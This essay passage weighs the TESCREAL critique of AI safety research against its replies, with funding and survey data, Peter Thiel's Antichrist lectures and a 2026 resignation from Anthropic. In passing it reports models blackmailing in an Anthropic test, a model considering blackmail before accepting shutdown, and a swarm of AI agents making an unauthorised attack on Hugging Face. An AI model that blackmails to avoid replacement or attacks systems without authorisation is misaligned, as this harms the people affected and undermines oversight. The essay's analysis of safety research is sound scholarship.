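The best-known argument that AI safety's priorities come from a quasi-religious ideology is by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. In a 2024 paper, they argue that seven overlapping movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do practically any intellectual task. They call these movements the TESCREAL bundle, after the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism (Yudkowsky's community), effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

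In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that transhumanism was first developed by twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. On this account, the other movements grew out of transhumanism or close to it, and they all share members, rich donors and an eschatology in which AGI brings either utopia or doom. Gebru and Torres think the movements' preoccupation with intelligence continues the eugenicists' contempt for supposedly inferior people. They also argue that talk of existential risk lets a company call itself a protector of humanity while it sells unsafe products.

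The genealogy is weak as an argument because the origins of an idea don't settle whether it is true. Julian Huxley's support for eugenics, for example, is not evidence about whether o3 breaks promises. But Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it is for, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore prefer systems with a definite purpose. The two studies from 2026 somewhat support this argument, since both teams had to limit their conclusions to the situations they had tried.

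In *Whose Safety?*, published in November 2026, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro use this genealogy to explain what safety research leaves out. They had a language model sort 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract. Safety research grew from 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025 and overtook research on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake".

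They acknowledge that part of this result follows from their definitions, because they told the model to count most work on social bias as ethics. They therefore also checked the papers' vocabulary, regardless of how the model had categorised them. Of 254 papers about race, only 3 described the harm in terms of safety. This is good evidence of a division of labour, but it doesn't show that eugenics caused the division. Researchers who study discrimination already had their own conferences and vocabulary when safety research began to grow quickly, and that may be enough to explain it.

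Their practical complaint, that AI safety frameworks neglect discrimination, is stronger. AI companies publish frameworks listing the dangers that will make them hold back a model. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but set no threshold for discrimination, although NVIDIA and Cohere include it. A model that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants could pass every test in most of these frameworks. That gap matters whether or not transhumanism has influenced the field.

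### The replies to Gebru and Torres

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders don't notice, much as Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted. But the TESCREAL label covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

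Brennan argues that the real dispute is about facts. People who think AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change, whatever their philosophy. This is right when the estimated risk is high. A 1 percent chance of losing all 8 billion people alive is 80 million expected deaths, which is alarming even to someone who counts only people alive today. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 deaths, and many ordinary dangers are worse. Only someone who also counts the trillions of people who might live later would still put extinction first. Philosophy therefore makes the most difference when people think the risk is tiny, and Brennan says hardly anyone who works on AI risk thinks so.

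*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) separates the concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. Everybody values justice, but people disagree about what it requires. In the same way, someone can reject the view of AGI's place in history that Gebru and Torres attack and still want AI to be safe. On this account, their criticism still applies to people who hold that view, and others can try to work out a better one.

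In Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, a futurist reports that longtermist arguments do not guide the daily decisions of the technologists he knows. That may be true, but personal acquaintance is weak evidence, and an idea can affect how funders spend their money even if engineers never think about it.

### Who does the research and who pays for it

Gebru and Torres's account of the field's early history is well supported. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and say that effective altruism heavily influenced its course. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* calls ideas from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk "foundational" to the field. The community has sustained itself partly through web forums and career advice, and Transformer's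 *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the community gave up some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how often safety and ethics researchers collaborate. In a network built from 6,442 papers, 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp, and about 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two camps. But they sorted papers by keywords, and about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both lists, so many researchers in the two camps evidently work on overlapping subjects.

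Philanthropic funding is also concentrated. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to effective altruism. The next philanthropic funder is mentioned in 10. But most of the growth in safety papers has come from outside the known safety organisations and funders. Five of the nine safety papers at these conferences in 2019 were linked to one of them, compared with 150 of 954, or about 16 percent, in 2026. The count will have missed some connections, but hardly enough to reverse the trend.

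These figures show that people outside the founding circle now do most of the published work, but not why they do it. A doctoral student may study how to break a model's safeguards because she fears extinction, because customers want secure products, or because the topic is fashionable. Conference papers also don't include a good deal of the research, such as *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic put on its own blog.

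Silva and Oduro were surprised to find only 28 papers on control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, 1.3 percent of the safety papers they counted. They see a mismatch between this small share and the case the field makes in public. The small share is also evidence against the idea that a story of doom determines researchers' daily work, though some researchers who study the inner workings of models surely hope to prevent a catastrophe.

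Surveys show that concern extends well beyond the forums. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. More than two thirds still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Only about 15 percent of those invited replied, and worried people may have been more likely to respond.

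*Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025), a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, also asked about familiarity with the literature. About 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek power. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both emphasize that argument, so most of the concerned experts can't have learned their concern from studying either writer closely. They could still have picked up a vaguer fear from films or newspapers. Both surveys predate the rapid progress of 2026.

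### Deference, high stakes, racing and fixed values

Many AI safety researchers work for companies that are trying to build superintelligence, although Yudkowsky, the field's most famous founder, wants that work stopped. In this they do not defer to him as disciples would, though readers of Geraci or Voegelin might expect them to. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition to the field's standard views, such as the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, than he and his colleagues had expected. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common deference is.

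The evidence is better for a sense that everything is at stake. Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. Asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it doesn't settle what to do today. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that people will survive and have to live with the surveillance.

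The same feeling can affect which findings researchers look for. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people". The models did produce the blackmail, so the finding is real. But a scenario chosen for its effect on an audience provides little evidence of how often a model misbehaves in an ordinary office, and a policymaker who hears only about the blackmail will probably get the wrong impression. The religious readings are most useful for understanding research on existing systems because they draw attention to why somebody chose a particular test, which the percentages alone don't show.

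The argument for racing is that dangerous AI is coming anyway, so careful people should build it first. Gilman reports a version from Marks, who says that those closest to the technology are the most alarmed and that competition keeps them building. Gilman sees the companies as Voegelin's initiates, sure that the machine is safer in their hands than in anyone else's. But governments with no interest in paradise have reasoned the same way about warships and missiles, so religion isn't needed to explain the argument. Voegelin's followers can still fairly question the belief that one's own side is the careful one, since a company can hardly vouch for itself.

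A better test of that belief is whether a company would accept a limit that also bound its rivals. Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for the race to slow down, and that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, publicly endorsed the idea. Their endorsements commit them to little until someone proposes to enforce a slowdown.

Current research shows little evidence of a wish to fix an AI's values permanently, which Moynihan criticized as a search for final answers. Kutasov and colleagues did want their training to last, and found that its effects survived a later round of reinforcement learning. But this doesn't make the values permanent, because Anthropic can revise the constitution and train a new model. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model considers blackmail, decides that the company has the right to replace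 it, and accepts being shut down. Alexander's Gardener would have to resist being shut down. The worry that fits this research better is that a private company writes the constitution, and most of the people it affects have no say in the revisions.

### Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, a billionaire technology investor and an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, used the apocalyptic reading against safety advocates. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist. In recordings obtained by The Washington Post, Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as people of that type.

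Thiel fears a single world government. He thinks people who are frightened enough of nuclear war, climate change or AI will hand over their freedom to whoever promises peace and safety, and that the Antichrist could come to power that way. Even without the theology, this is a serious political objection to a global ban on AI research. A body able to enforce the ban everywhere would be very powerful, and Hanson made a similar point about the long reflection. Advocates of a ban need to say who would oversee that body.

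The theology makes the objection worse, because if the Antichrist gains power by warning of catastrophe, a more convincing warning makes the person who gives it look more sinister. Evidence of danger can then no longer count in that person's favour. Voegelin accused the thinkers he called gnostics of forbidding questions that threatened their systems. Under Thiel's reading, people may ask whether AI is dangerous, but those who answer "yes" become suspects. This reading also suits Thiel's interests as an investor in AI companies, because it puts their critics on the side of the Antichrist.

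Gebru and Torres list Thiel among the rich men who promote the TESCREAL ideologies or their vision of the future. So one religious reading puts Thiel in the same movement as Yudkowsky, while Thiel's own reading makes Yudkowsky a forerunner of the Antichrist. There are resemblances to support both readings, but neither helps anyone decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

### The resignation of September 2026

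In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training advanced models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the industry was "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger and Marks publicly supported him, speaking only for themselves.

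Gilman used the resignation to introduce his comparison with Voegelin's gnostics, and added that the heads of AI companies cast themselves as prophets or gods. He also repeated a critic's remark that Hubinger had more or less made up his figure of 10 percent. That is a fair challenge, because Hubinger would need to explain how he reached the number. The comparison with prophets is a much weaker criticism of Coxon, who quit the work and did not claim to be the right man to finish it.

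Several of the Christians whom Evangelicals Now interviewed were more down to earth than the secular critic. Gavin Merrifield, who leads the organisation Christians in Science, suspected that the companies became cautious just as their investments began to look shaky. That could explain why a chief executive calls for a slowdown, but it is a poor explanation for why an employee quits. John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought talk of extinction "overblown" but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, was reminded of the Tower of Babel and blamed both companies that seek money to build a utopia and politicians who fear Armageddon.

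Wyatt's distinction is the one that matters for policy. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents launched an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Because of that attack, even people who think Coxon's forecast is nonsense have reason to demand better security. But 70 British MPs and peers went much further, proposing to the Prime Minister an international agreement to prohibit superintelligent AI. An attack on one website can't justify a ban by itself. Supporters of the ban also have to show that much more capable agents would be much harder to stop, and that a ban would work.
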